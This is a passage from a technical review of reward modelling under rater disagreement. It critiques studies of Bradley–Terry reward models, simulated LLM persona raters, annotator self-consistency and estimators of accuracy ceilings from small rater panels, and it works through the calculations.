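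But a single Bradley–Terry model can predict 60%, which gives the lowest penalty possible for any scorer without information about the group. The proof doesn't rely on the model giving each answer one score, so the error in the theorem comes from not knowing who is rating rather than from the model's form. Neither a larger network nor a pairwise judge would remove it.

Shen and colleagues' system supplies some of the missing information. It trains several reward functions and a small network that weights them according to the request and a written description of what the user wants. On HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate labels for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, the system was right 78.3% of the time, against 76.3% for a single reward model. A mixture with fixed weights scored 76.0%, so using several reward functions didn't improve accuracy by itself.

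The gain was much larger on a second dataset, RPR, whose labels follow nine criteria such as clarity and humour. The single model scored 65.9% on it, and the full system scored 82.2%. Most of that gap probably comes from the training data, because a single reward model trained on a larger collection of preferences scored 80.0% on the same test. The full system scored 81.1% when its reward functions came from that collection.

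### What richer representations can and cannot fix

A reward model usually converts an answer into a list of numbers, its representation, and calculates the score from that list. Two answers with the same representation always get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, examine what happens as the representation becomes more detailed. They assume that each rater follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, and they compare the reward model with an ideal predictor that knows the pooled share for every pair. The reward model's extra penalty is the sum of two parts:

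extra penalty = embedding loss + agreement cost

Embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. Agreement cost arises when no set of scores reproduces the preferences that the representation preserves.

In the same cycle, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If A and C have the same representation, the reward model must predict 50% for that pair, although two thirds of raters prefer C. Once all three answers have different representations, the embedding loss is zero, but no scores can fit the cycle. Fitting two thirds on each pair would require A to score 0.69 above B, B to score 0.69 above C, and C to score 0.69 above A. Those gaps add up to 2.08, but the gaps between fixed scores must add up to zero around the cycle.

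Dong and colleagues call this a tradeoff because a richer representation lowers the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost. They conclude that the best amount of detail depends on the dataset and may lie somewhere in the middle. The cycle doesn't support this conclusion, because with either representation the best model predicts 50% for every pair and has an extra penalty of 0.057. That penalty is all embedding loss with the coarse representation and all agreement cost with the detailed one.

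More generally, if each new representation keeps all the old distinctions and the scores are unrestricted, the lowest possible total cannot rise, because the old scores are still available. Dong and colleagues prove lower limits on the two parts that move in opposite directions, but this doesn't imply that their sum has a minimum in the middle. Their limits also apply only to reward models whose predictions are never more extreme than the pooled share given the representation. This restriction excludes the best-fitting model in the 80–20 example above, which predicts 87% for a pair that splits 80–20, although they describe the restriction as mild.

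In their experiments on synthetic data and human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the total penalty was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Given the argument above, that pattern probably comes from how they fitted the models or chose the representations, rather than from an unavoidable drawback of detail. Developers may still see it in practice, because they also have limited data and imperfect training.

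Richer representations can thus remove the embedding loss but not the agreement cost. Removing the agreement cost takes a scorer that compares pairs of answers directly or uses information about the rater. Its size depends on how often real preferences form cycles or otherwise fail to fit a single scale. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Liu and others that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. That can't hold for every population, because raters who all share one ranking never produce a cycle. One cycle among many answers may also add very little to the agreement cost on average. If three raters each ranked three answers at random, a cycle would appear one time in 18.

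### Disagreement treated as random choice

The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has one fixed reward and that all the irreducible uncertainty is in the rater's random choice between two answers. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, states this assumption in an appendix. If raters split 60–40 in favour of answer A, the model treats every rater as having a 60% chance of choosing A, so their labels differ only by chance.

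As the previous section showed, labels collected once per rater could equally come from raters with firm but opposed preferences. The standard model obscures this possibility, especially when the group splits evenly. It then gives both answers the same reward, as if every rater were indifferent, even though half may find A useless and the other half may find B useless.

*RewardUQ* compares methods that add upper and lower bounds to each reward, for example by training several reward models and measuring how far their scores differ. The bounds reflect uncertainty from limited training data, so they help developers decide where to collect more labels, but they don't measure disagreement between raters. With 10,000 independent labels on a pair of answers that splits raters 60–40, a developer could estimate the share who prefer each answer to within about one percentage point, and the bounds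 would be narrow however deeply the group was divided.

*RewardUQ* also describes an alternative model in which each answer's reward varies randomly around an average, with more variation for some answers than others. Greater variation pulls the predicted probability towards 50%, so the model can represent some answers as more contested. But it draws the variation separately for the two answers, so it cannot represent that the people who like one answer are the ones who dislike the other.

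## Experiments with simulated raters

Most human datasets have only a few labels per answer, which makes it hard to calculate the limit that rater disagreement places on prediction. LLMs can simulate raters cheaply enough to score every answer, more than once if necessary. Sprejer and colleagues collected scores from 14 simulated raters per answer, and their published results allow a rough estimate of the limit. This estimate suggests that disagreement caused less of the lost performance than they concluded.

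### Ten judges and fourteen personas

Sprejer and colleagues took 2,000 requests and answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of LLM answers that GPT-4 had already scored. They wrote 14 personas, each with a one-line description of its tastes. For example, the CEO likes concise, practical answers, the therapist values empathy, and the non-native speaker wants simple vocabulary without idioms. An LLM playing each persona was told to follow that persona's tastes and gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 10.

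The ten judges, by contrast, followed detailed rubrics and gave scores from 0 to 4. The truthfulness judge could give no more than 0.9 to an answer with a false central claim. Sprejer and colleagues trained two kinds of aggregator on these scores. One, a generalised additive model (GAM), fits a smooth curve to each judge's score and adds up the ten results. It can learn that clarity matters more at the low end of the scale, but not that creativity counts only when the answer is true. The other, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), is a small neural network that can learn such interactions between scores. Sprejer and colleagues trained both on 80% of the data, which left 400 answers for testing.

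Sprejer and colleagues mainly trained aggregators to predict the score given by one persona, drawn at random for each answer. They then trained new aggregators on other labels for comparison.

| Target | R² |
|---|---|
| One randomly drawn persona per answer | 0.575 (GAM), 0.578 (MLP) |
| Mean of all 14 personas | 0.695 (GAM), 0.690 (MLP) |
| The student persona, easiest to predict | 0.693 |
| The child persona, hardest to predict | 0.442 |
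| GPT-4's original scores | 0.625 |

On the main target, a simple average of the ten judges, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, had an R² of 0.498, and the best single judge had 0.353. Fitting a straight line to one of these scores raised the R² to 0.544. A better choice of scale alone could therefore have provided more than half of the aggregators' advantage over the simple average.

Averaging the personas raised R² by about 20%, which Sprejer and colleagues take as evidence that preference diversity is the main constraint. The increase shows that disagreement lowers R², but not that it does so more than everything else.

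### How much of the loss comes from disagreement

The ceiling estimate below uses only the R² values published by Sprejer and colleagues and the variance formula for ratings. They don't calculate a ceiling themselves.

If a persona is equally likely to be any of the 14, its expected mark for an answer is the mean of the 14 marks. The prediction with the lowest squared error is therefore the same for a random persona as for the persona mean. Let C be the ceiling for a random persona's mark, which is the share of the variance in single marks that comes from differences between the answers' means. A predictor that explains 70% of the variance in the means will explain 70% of C, and none of the personas' deviations from the mean. In general:

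R² for a random persona = C × R² for the persona mean

For the GAM, C = 0.575/0.695, or about 0.83. The MLP's figures give 0.84.

| Share of the variance in single marks | GAM | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the aggregator | 0.575 | 0.578 |
| Lost to differences between personas on the same answer | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Lost elsewhere | 0.25 | 0.26 |

On these figures, disagreement among the 14 personas accounts for about two fifths of the unexplained variance. A perfect predictor could have raised the R² from 0.575 to 0.83 without any change in that disagreement.

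These shares can be converted roughly into points using results from an earlier version of the experiment, which Faustino, a member of the same team, describes in a blog post. That version used 10,000 answers and eight personas. Its MLP had a mean squared error of 3.06 and an R² of 0.57, which implies a total variance of about 7.1. If marks in the later experiment varied as much, a persona's mark typically differed from the personas' mean by about 1.1 points out of 10, and the GAM's prediction typically differed from that mean by about 1.3 points.

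The estimate assumes that both targets used the same test answers and that the random persona came from the same 14 that make up the mean. It also assumes that the aggregator trained on single marks predicts the mean as well as the one trained on the mean does, which is probably false because single marks are noisier training labels. If it reached only 0.67 against the mean instead of 0.695, C would be 0.575/0.67, or 0.86, and disagreement would account for 0.14 of the variance instead of 0.17. Correcting for worse training labels always lowers the estimate, so 0.17 is more likely to be too high than too low.

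The correction is probably small for the GAM. It has roughly 50 to 100 adjustable coefficients and 1,600 training examples, so by the usual approximation for least squares, the noisier labels add error equal to 0.01 of the variance or less. That would reduce the share attributed to disagreement to about 0.16. In a separate test by Sprejer and colleagues, R² stayed above 0.50 when up to 30% of the training personas had random errors of about three points added to their marks, which also suggests that the aggregators are fairly robust to noisy labels.

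Sampling error is a bigger worry. Sprejer and colleagues report no error bars, which their checklist describes as not relevant to the experiments. With 400 test answers, a standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.575 ± 0.06 and 0.695 ± 0.05. If the two errors were independent, C could be from about 0.72 to 0.94. The true range is probably narrower, because an unusually easy or hard set of test answers would affect both figures. Still, if C were near 0.72, disagreement would be the larger loss. The published results therefore don't show conclusively which loss is larger, though the best estimate goes against Sprejer and colleagues' conclusion.

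The single-persona results support the same conclusion. Training and testing an aggregator on one persona removes disagreement between raters, yet the best of the 14 results was 0.693. The child persona, at 0.442, was harder to predict than a random mixture of all 14 personas.

### Where the rest could be lost

Personas may give different marks to the same answer on different runs. Sprejer and colleagues suggest that this explains why some personas were harder to predict than others. The 0.17 includes any such inconsistency, since it can't be separated from stable disagreement with only one mark per persona. But inconsistency can explain very little of the 0.25. Even if the whole 0.17 came from independent variation between runs, that variation would account for only about 0.013 of the variance in the mean of 14 marks.

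The form of the aggregator doesn't seem to matter much either. The MLP can represent combinations of judges that the GAM can't, yet their R² values differ by only 0.003 to 0.005. Such combinations either add little or need more than 1,600 examples to learn. Faustino's version had five times as much data and reached an R² of 0.57 with the MLP and 0.56 with the GAM, so more data of the same kind may not help much. That version used eight personas, different from the later 14, so the comparison is rough.

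The remaining possible cause is the input, since both aggregators received the judges' scores but not the answers. None of the ten rubrics covers empathy, which matters to the therapist, or whether an eight-year-old would find an answer fun. This missing information could explain the child's low R² just as well as inconsistency does. The student's wish for clear, step-by-step explanations, however, is close to the rubrics for clarity and explanatory depth. The judges' scores may also contain random errors, which repeated scoring would reduce. By elimination, the input is the most likely source of most of the 0.25, but the paper does not test this directly.

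The paper's ranking of the judges doesn't help to test it. The GAM relied most consistently on truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency, and least on honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth. Sprejer and colleagues measured importance as one minus a p-value, which reflects how strong the evidence is that a judge's score has any effect, not how large the effect is. A judge may also rank low because the test answers hardly differ on the quality it scores. If nearly all of them are harmless, a harmlessness score can't explain why personas liked some more than others.

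### Figures in the paper that don't fit together

An appendix to the paper gives correlations between the judges' average score and two of the targets, and these don't match the main results. The correlation with the mixed personas' marks is 0.62. Its square, 0.38, is the highest R² that any straight-line rescaling of the judges' average could reach on the same data, but the main text reports 0.498 for one such rescaling. For GPT-4's scores, the correlation is 0.89 and its square is 0.79. An aggregator with all ten scores could calculate their average, so its R² should be about as high, but the reported value is 0.625.

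Both gaps are too large to be due to chance in samples of 400 or more. The correlations may come from different answers or an earlier set of labels. The mismatch matters because it changes how much disagreement appears to reduce predictability. Replacing GPT-4's scores with mixed personas lowers the explained variance from 0.79 to 0.38 according to the correlations, but only from 0.625 to 0.578 according to the main results.

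Even the larger drop wouldn't measure disagreement alone. UltraFeedback has rubrics for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and four of the ten judges score those same qualities. GPT-4's scores should therefore be easier to predict from the judges than a persona's free choice, even if all the personas agreed with each other.

The appendix also describes the label used for training or evaluation as the mean across personas, whereas in the main text the label comes from one randomly drawn persona per answer. The estimate of C depends on the main text being right. Sprejer and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could check which description is correct and add error bars.

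### Simulated annotators that follow a known formula

Richie and colleagues used a simpler simulation to study whether agreement between annotators limits a model's performance. They generated the labels from a formula, so they knew every probability in advance. Each item was a single number x drawn from a normal distribution, and each of the two simulated annotators had probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)) of labelling it 1. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 labels, half from each annotator, and tested it on 100 items that both annotators had labelled. They repeated this 100 times.

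The model's average F1 score was 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. Cohen's kappa was about 0.35 between the model and the annotators, and about 0.16 among the annotators.

Richie and colleagues don't calculate the ceiling, but the known formula makes it possible. Averaging the larger of the two label probabilities over all values of x gives a maximum accuracy of about 67%, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.34. The model, with a kappa of 0.35, had therefore reached the ceiling, apart from chance variation. Its kappa was low entirely because of the annotators' random choices, but the same score on real data would look like a sign of a weak model.

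In their second experiment, Richie and colleagues varied the conditions. The annotators could have different thresholds for giving the label 1, or could choose less randomly. A second variable could influence the annotators but be withheld from the model, and the model's own predictions could be random. The model beat the agreement between annotators in 46 of 54 combinations. Seven of the eight exceptions involved random predictions. In the other, the model predicted consistently but lacked the second variable, and the annotators had identical thresholds and chose almost consistently.

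Accuracy figures calculated from the formulas show why the result reverses. When annotators choose nearly consistently and use only x, two of them agree on about 87% of items, and a well-fitted model matches either one on about 91%. If the annotators also use a second variable, with half the weight of x, that the model never receives, their agreement rises slightly to about 89% because the combined signal is stronger. The model then matches them on only about 83% of items because it can't predict the second variable's effect.

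The aggregators in Sprejer and colleagues' system are probably also below their ceiling, and their limited input is the likely reason. If C is 0.83, the marks of two different personas on the same answer have a correlation of about 0.81. The MLP's R² of 0.578 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76 with a random persona, if its predictions are well calibrated. A scorer whose correlation with raters is lower than the correlation between raters must be below its ceiling, which here is about 0.91.

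Richie and colleagues also found that the model's advantage grew when the two annotators had different thresholds. The model learned a threshold between theirs, so it was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. Disagreement lowers the model's score in such cases, but it lowers the agreement between annotators more.

### How closely LLM personas resemble people

A ceiling of 0.83 for 14 personas would apply to people only if the personas disagreed about as much as people do, and they may well disagree less. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared LLM personas with the people they represented in four public datasets, mostly of survey answers and responses in social-science experiments. In three of the datasets, the standard deviation of the personas' answers to a typical question was between 49% and 63% of the human one. In the fourth, a political survey, the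 spread was almost the same.

This could lower the ceiling considerably. Suppose the 14 personas' marks on each answer had only 63% of the spread of human marks, while the average mark for each answer was the same. With human raters, the variance within answers would then be about 2.5 times as large, and the ceiling would fall from 0.83 to about 0.65. This is only an illustration, because Sprejer and colleagues chose characters with strongly contrasting tastes, so their personas might vary more than survey personas do, or even more than ordinary users.

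LLM raters can also rate answers as more different from one another than people would, which raises the ceiling. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (da Silva, Minetto and colleagues, 2026), 24 personas judged the sentiment of 50 street scenes on a five-point scale. They chose one of the two extreme labels 77.8% of the time, compared with 35.3% in the human labels. A persona's gender had no measurable effect, its politics had almost none, and its economic status and personality had modest effects. The same model with no persona matched the human labels at least as well as the personas did.

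Even personas with a realistic spread of answers may not disagree the way people do. Ahn and colleagues measured how well personas predicted each person's deviation from the average human answer to a question. The personas explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variance in these deviations. In all four datasets, predicting each person's answer from the average of the other participants' answers was more accurate than using the personas. In a model they also examined, fine-tuning on participants' earlier answers raised the spread from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model captured less of how particular people responded to particular questions.

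Part of the problem may be that persona descriptions contain too little information. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Hu and Collier (2024) that persona variables usually explain less than 10% of the variation in human annotations. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, an LLM explained 2.19% of individual deviations when given demographic descriptions and 4.44% when given a full record of earlier surveys. A simple regression explained 9.00% using the same records and other participants' answers to the question. So the records contained some information that the LLM didn't use, although the LLM also lacked the other participants' answers.

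Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to preference labelling in *PRISM-X*. They asked 530 people in 52 countries to talk to four chatbots and rank them, and had GPT-4o play each participant in a parallel experiment, with instructions that included the participant's demographics, values and stated wishes for AI. When GPT-4o ranked the participants' own conversations, the estimated overall popularity of the four models correlated at 0.99 with the human result. But it picked the participant's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held its own conversations first, it picked the favourite 32.3% of the time.

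As a benchmark, Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's ranking with the ranking implied by the same person's numerical ratings, and the favourites matched 68.8% of the time. They treat this figure as a ceiling, but it measures agreement between two noisy reports by one person, so a perfect predictor could exceed it for the same reason that it can exceed agreement between two raters. Even so, the simulation's 40.1% is far enough below 68.8% to count as a poor result. Averages over many simulated users can be accurate while most of the individual predictions are poor, but the ceiling depends on differences between individuals.

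Similar problems appear when personas replace the annotators. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) compared eight personas' labels with those of human annotators on a dataset of abusive language. One persona resembled seven of the eight human annotators to varying degrees, another resembled the eighth, and the other six resembled none of them.

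Studies differ widely on how consistent personas are with themselves. In da Silva and colleagues' experiment, an average of 87% of a persona's 50 copies gave the most common label. But the researchers had fixed the random seed and turned the model's randomness almost off, so the result is weak evidence about personas run with ordinary settings. *Stable Personas* (2026) attributes about 90% of the variance in its scores to the persona and about 7% to differences between repeated runs. Its personas had different intensities of ADHD symptoms, which the scores measured, so large differences between personas were to be expected. *Measure what Matters* (2025), which used workplace-style judgment questions, attributes 3.75% to the persona, about 39% to the scenario and 57% to everything else. The paper cautions that the 57% includes differences in how personas respond to particular scenarios, as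 well as noise. None of these percentages can replace the repeat marks missing from Sprejer and colleagues' data.

Simulated raters can still support a fair comparison between methods. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) sets out conditions under which replacing people with personas amounts to changing the population that evaluates the methods. One condition is that an entry's score depends only on what was submitted, not on how it was produced. Under such conditions, a finding that a GAM beats a plain average is valid for the personas, just as a finding from French raters is valid for French raters, but it may not hold for another population. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also a risk of circularity, because both their judges and their raters are LLMs. If both overrate confident-sounding answers, for example, the aggregator's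 R² will be higher with simulated raters than with people.

### A design that would separate the causes

Sprejer and colleagues could extend the same experiment to find out where their system loses performance. Each change in the table isolates one possible source of loss.

| Change to the experiment | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Each persona marks every answer at least twice, in separate runs | How much of the variation within answers is stable disagreement and how much is inconsistency |
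| One trained aggregator predicts both single marks and the persona mean for the same test answers | The ceiling, without assuming that two separately trained aggregators are equally good |
| The aggregator also receives the persona's identity | How much stable disagreement it can predict from the judges' scores |
| Another model predicts the persona mean from the request and answer themselves | At least some of the information missing from the judges' scores |
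| The aggregators train on 400, 800 and 1,600 answers | Whether more data would reduce the error |

A second full set of marks would take 28,000 short LLM calls, 14 for each of the 2,000 answers. The personas should keep the same settings, because lowering the model's randomness would hide the inconsistency that the repeat marks are meant to measure. Ahn and colleagues did this kind of analysis with human data. In one of their datasets, people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in their deviations from the average answer persisted. No predictor could explain more than that share, and the LLM personas explained 5.28%.

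If a model that read the answers predicted the persona mean with an R² of 0.90, for instance, then at least 0.17 of the 0.25 lost elsewhere would be due to information missing from the judges' scores. An R² of 0.70 or less would be harder to interpret, since the text model might have failed to learn from 1,600 examples. Error bars from repeatedly resampling the test answers would show whether such differences were larger than chance alone would produce.

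The experiment would also need human marks. Several people could mark a few hundred of the answers the personas marked, then mark some of them again a few weeks later. Researchers could then compare the spread of human marks on each answer with the spread of the personas' marks, and check whether people and personas disagree about the same answers. They could also train a scorer on the personas' marks and measure how well it predicts the human ones, to test whether improvements made with simulated raters carry over to people.

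## Estimating the ceiling from repeated and multiple ratings

Developers have to estimate the ceiling from a handful of labels for each item, usually one per rater. They can ask the same raters again to measure how much of the variation comes from individual raters' inconsistency, and ask more raters to measure how far people differ on a single item. With only three or four raters, the simplest calculation overestimates the ceiling.

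### Asking the same person twice

In the three-pair example, two raters give the same label 64% of the time. At least three explanations fit that figure equally well, and a second round of labels from the same people would distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Two raters agree | A rater repeats their own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Raters have settled preferences and never slip | 64% | 100% |
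| Raters have settled preferences but report the opposite one time in ten | 64% | 82% |
| Raters all have the same 90%, 30% and 60% leanings and choose at random each time | 64% | 64% |

Dividing the rate at which raters contradict themselves by the rate at which they disagree with each other gives the share of the variance in labels that comes from inconsistency. With two options, the chance that two raters disagree on an item is twice the variance of its labels, and the chance that one rater contradicts their own earlier label is twice the part of that variance that comes from inconsistency. In the middle row the share is 18/36, or half, which matches the equal amounts of stable disagreement and inattention calculated earlier. The same division works with three or more labels.

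The second round of ratings has to come late enough that people don't simply remember their answers. If it comes too late, some of them will have changed their minds, which looks the same in the data as inconsistency.

Researchers rarely collect repeated ratings from the same rater. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the main archive of language-processing research, which lists more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. More than half concerned machine translation, mostly judgments of translation quality. Of the tasks studied, this is probably the closest to judging chatbot answers. Fifteen papers didn't give enough information to work out how long raters waited between ratings, and most of the others repeated the items within a single session. Two papers compared different intervals, and both found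 that raters became less consistent as the interval grew.

Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks and labelled them again two weeks later. The last column below is calculated from their results using the division described above.

| Task | Two raters agree | A rater repeats their own label | Share of disagreement due to inconsistency |
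|---|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

Xu and Jurgens cite the overall rate of self-contradiction, 25.8%, as about 25%. On these results, inconsistency accounts for roughly three quarters of the disagreement between raters. The share may be lower for ordinary items, because the experiment used only items that had divided earlier raters, and people may have no firm view on many of those. The percentages are also rough because there were only 16 raters. Disagreement was most stable when raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task researchers usually consider more objective than judging offence or sentiment.

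Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two rates to classify individual items. An item would count as subjective if raters disagreed with each other but not with themselves, and as ambiguous or difficult if they did both. Two researchers read the items and classified them by judgment, but their classifications had no significant relationship to the two rates, and the researchers often disagreed with each other. Repeat labels can measure how much of the disagreement in a dataset is stable, but this study does not support using them to explain why a particular item divides people.

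None of the four tasks involves choosing between chatbot answers, so developers who need a rate for preference labels should collect their own repeated labels rather than use the 74%. Sprejer and colleagues' experiment has no such repeated labels.

### Removing inconsistency from the test labels

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use repeat labels to estimate what a test set would look like if raters never contradicted themselves. They define a rater's primary label as the one that person would give an item most often over many attentive attempts, with no memory of earlier ones. The flip probability is the chance that a single label differs from the rater's primary label.

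With two options, a rater gives the same label twice if both labels are primary or if both are flipped. The flip probability therefore follows from the rate of self-contradiction:

self-contradiction = 2 × flip × (1 − flip)

flip = (1 − √(1 − 2 × self-contradiction)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues' main example is a dataset of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. Between four and ten raters judged whether each comment was toxic, and the dataset includes about 100,000 repeat labels. Almost no comment has enough repeats to estimate its own flip probability, so Gordon and colleagues grouped the comments into 20 bands by the share of raters who gave a particular label, then estimated one flip probability per band. In the band from 55% to 60%, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a flip probability of about 0.176.

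The next step corrects the observed shares. Suppose six of ten raters call a comment in that band toxic:

share of primary labels = (observed share − flip) / (1 − 2 × flip) = (0.6 − 0.176) / 0.648 ≈ 0.65

So an observed split of 60–40 becomes an estimated split of 65–35 in primary labels. If a label's observed share is below the flip probability, the method sets that share to zero, so a lone dissenter's label can disappear from the test set even if the dissent was sincere and lasting.

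Finally, Gordon and colleagues draw about ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and test classifiers on them. One is an "oracle" that always gives the majority's label. It would score perfectly on an ordinary test set with one majority label per comment. On the corrected labels, it is wrong for every rater whose primary label differs from the majority's, so its errors come from stable disagreement.

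The paper's best-known result is a fall in ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic example above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counted as half. The 0.95 is the best published model's result on majority labels, while the 0.73 comes from a different classifier, the oracle, on corrected labels. Gordon and colleagues also tested one real model on both kinds of labels, and its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

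The real model's ROC AUC of 0.726 is close to the oracle's 0.734, but the ceiling for toxicity on this measure is probably higher than both. Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's results as the highest possible for any classifier, which is correct for accuracy but not for ROC AUC, because the oracle only answers yes or no. A classifier with graded scores can rank a comment that 90% of raters call toxic above one that 60% call toxic, while the oracle gives both the same score. In the three-pair example, always giving the majority's answer produces a ROC AUC of 0.71, and ranking the pairs by the share of raters who prefer A produces 0.78.

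The oracle's recall was 0.494, so when a rater's primary label was "toxic", the majority agreed only about half the time.

The difference between the oracle's results on raw and corrected labels shows how much inconsistency lowers its score. The remaining gap between the corrected result and a perfect score is due to stable disagreement.

| Task | Source of the flip estimate | Oracle on raw labels | Oracle on corrected labels |
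|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ROC AUC) | Repeat labels | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Adult web content (accuracy) | Repeat labels | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | Patterns across raters | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Objects in photographs (accuracy) | Patterns across raters | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Word senses (accuracy) | Patterns across raters | 98.7% | 99.7% |

For adult content, almost all the loss is stable disagreement. The large correction for credibility is less certain because that dataset has no repeat labels. Gordon and colleagues estimated flips there with a technique from recommender systems, which predicts each rater's labels from those of similar raters, and counted each wrong prediction as a flip. This method counts an opinion that no similar rater shares as a flip, even if the rater holds it consistently. On adult content, where they tried both methods, the average flip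 probability was 0.054 with repeat labels and 0.226 with the recommender technique.

Gordon and colleagues also checked the method against 577 comments that at least one rater had labelled three or more times. They treated each such rater's most frequent label as the primary one. Starting from a single label per rater, the correction closed 27% of the gap between the oracle's accuracy on single labels and its accuracy on primary labels, and 36% of the corresponding gap in ROC AUC.

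A score on corrected labels measures something different from a score on raw ones. If a rater would call a comment toxic 55% of the time, their primary label is "toxic", and a scorer gets no credit for predicting "not toxic", even though the rater might well accept that answer. Developers should therefore compare a scorer's result on corrected labels only with a ceiling for corrected labels.

### Why few raters make disagreement look too small

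Ishida and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error rate for choices between two answers by averaging the smaller observed vote share across items. If four of five raters choose A, the item contributes 0.2. Researchers often call these observed shares soft labels. The method doesn't require a trained model or access to the items, so a hospital could apply it to doctors' votes without storing patients' records.

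The estimate is correct on average if the shares are exact, but small panels give only rough shares, and taking the smaller share biases the estimated error downward. If a pair splits the group 60–40, a panel of three raters is unanimous 28% of the time, and the pair then contributes zero to the estimated error. Otherwise the panel splits two to one, and the pair contributes a third. The average contribution is 0.24, but the true value is 0.4. With one rater per item, the estimated error is always zero.

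This is what the method would report, on average, for the three pairs:

| Raters per item | Estimated lowest error | Apparent accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.180 | 82.0% |
| 5 | 0.217 | 78.3% |
| 9 | 0.241 | 75.9% |
| The whole group | 0.267 | 73.3% |

A developer with three raters per item would compare a perfect scorer's 73.3% with 82% and look for a fault that isn't there.

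Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, prove that the estimate is never too high on average. They also show that the shortfall depends on how evenly an item divides the group. If a share q prefers A and there are m raters, the shortfall for that item is at most

q(1 − q) / (m × |2q − 1|)

For a 90–10 split, this limit is about 0.11/m, and for a 60–40 split it is 1.2/m. A separate limit applies near 50–50, where the formula grows without bound. People rarely disagree about images of animals and vehicles, so the estimate is good for them. For 10,000 such images with about 50 labels each, Ushio and colleagues put the largest possible shortfall at 0.003. The earlier limit from Ishida and colleagues was 0.557, which is too large to be informative because the error rate can't exceed 0.5. Estimating the ceiling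 is much harder for preference labels because many pairs are close and most have only a few raters.

Developers could remove the bias if they knew which answer the whole group preferred. They would average the observed share of votes for the other answer, even when that answer won the panel's vote. Ishida and colleagues prove that this works, but developers seldom know the whole group's preference.

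The maximum R² is easier to estimate. Pairwise agreement does not have this bias, even with two raters per item. Nor does the variance of the marks on each item, if developers divide by one less than the number of raters. More raters only make these estimates more precise. Pairwise agreement puts the accuracy ceiling between 64% and about 76%, which excludes the 82% estimated from three raters' vote shares.

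With five raters per item, a developer can raise the lower end of that range by predicting each rater's label from the majority of the other four, breaking ties at random. In the three-pair example, this would be right about 67% of the time. The ceiling can't be lower than this method's expected accuracy, because the other raters' votes are themselves a predictor of the group's labels.

The estimate can also be wrong if the ratings were collected under different conditions from the labels being predicted. Ishida and colleagues estimated the lowest possible error from vote shares in CIFAR-10H, where about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 small, blurry images. The original labels came mainly from searches for the full-size pictures. People were less sure about the small versions, so the estimate was higher than a model's error on the original labels. When Ishida and colleagues drew the test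 labels from CIFAR-10H as well, the model's error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

Ushio and colleagues correct for unreliable vote shares using only one label per item, collected under the right conditions. They sort the items by the unreliable shares and fit a curve that never falls to the reliable labels. Their estimate is the average, across items, of the smaller of the two shares given by the curve. It approaches the true value as the number of items grows, as long as the unreliable shares put the items in the right order. A developer might try this with raters' strength-of-preference ratings or an LLM's stated confidence in place of the vote shares.

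If the shares order the items poorly, the estimated lowest error will be too high instead. Suppose half the items are clearly positive and half clearly negative, but the unreliable shares contain no information about which is which. The fitted curve will be close to 50% everywhere, and the estimated lowest error will be close to 0.5 when the true value is zero. The remedy also doesn't solve the shortage of raters. On a set of yes-or-no emotion labels, Inoshita found that a simplified version gave the same lowest error as raw vote shares, 0.027, while a correction for small panels gave 0.037.

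### How much the choice of estimator matters

Inoshita's framework, BACE (Bias-corrected Affective Ceiling Estimation), measures how far the answer depends on such choices. Its main dataset is GoEmotions, in which people labelled texts as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. Each text has only 3.4 raters on average, too few to show how a group divides among 28 labels, so Inoshita merged the labels into seven categories and, separately, into four.

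BACE treats a random rater's label, the panel's majority label and the distribution of raters' labels as separate prediction targets, because an error floor for one shouldn't be compared with a classifier's error on another. The results below are all for predicting one random rater's label.

With seven categories, the lowest possible error is estimated at 0.258 from raw vote shares and 0.391 from NSB (Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek), a Bayesian estimator for small samples. A third estimator gives 0.379. It supplements the few labels on each text by learning from all the texts which emotions people tend to confuse and how often they are unanimous. The classifier that Inoshita tested has an error of 0.388, which is far above the first estimate but close to the other two.

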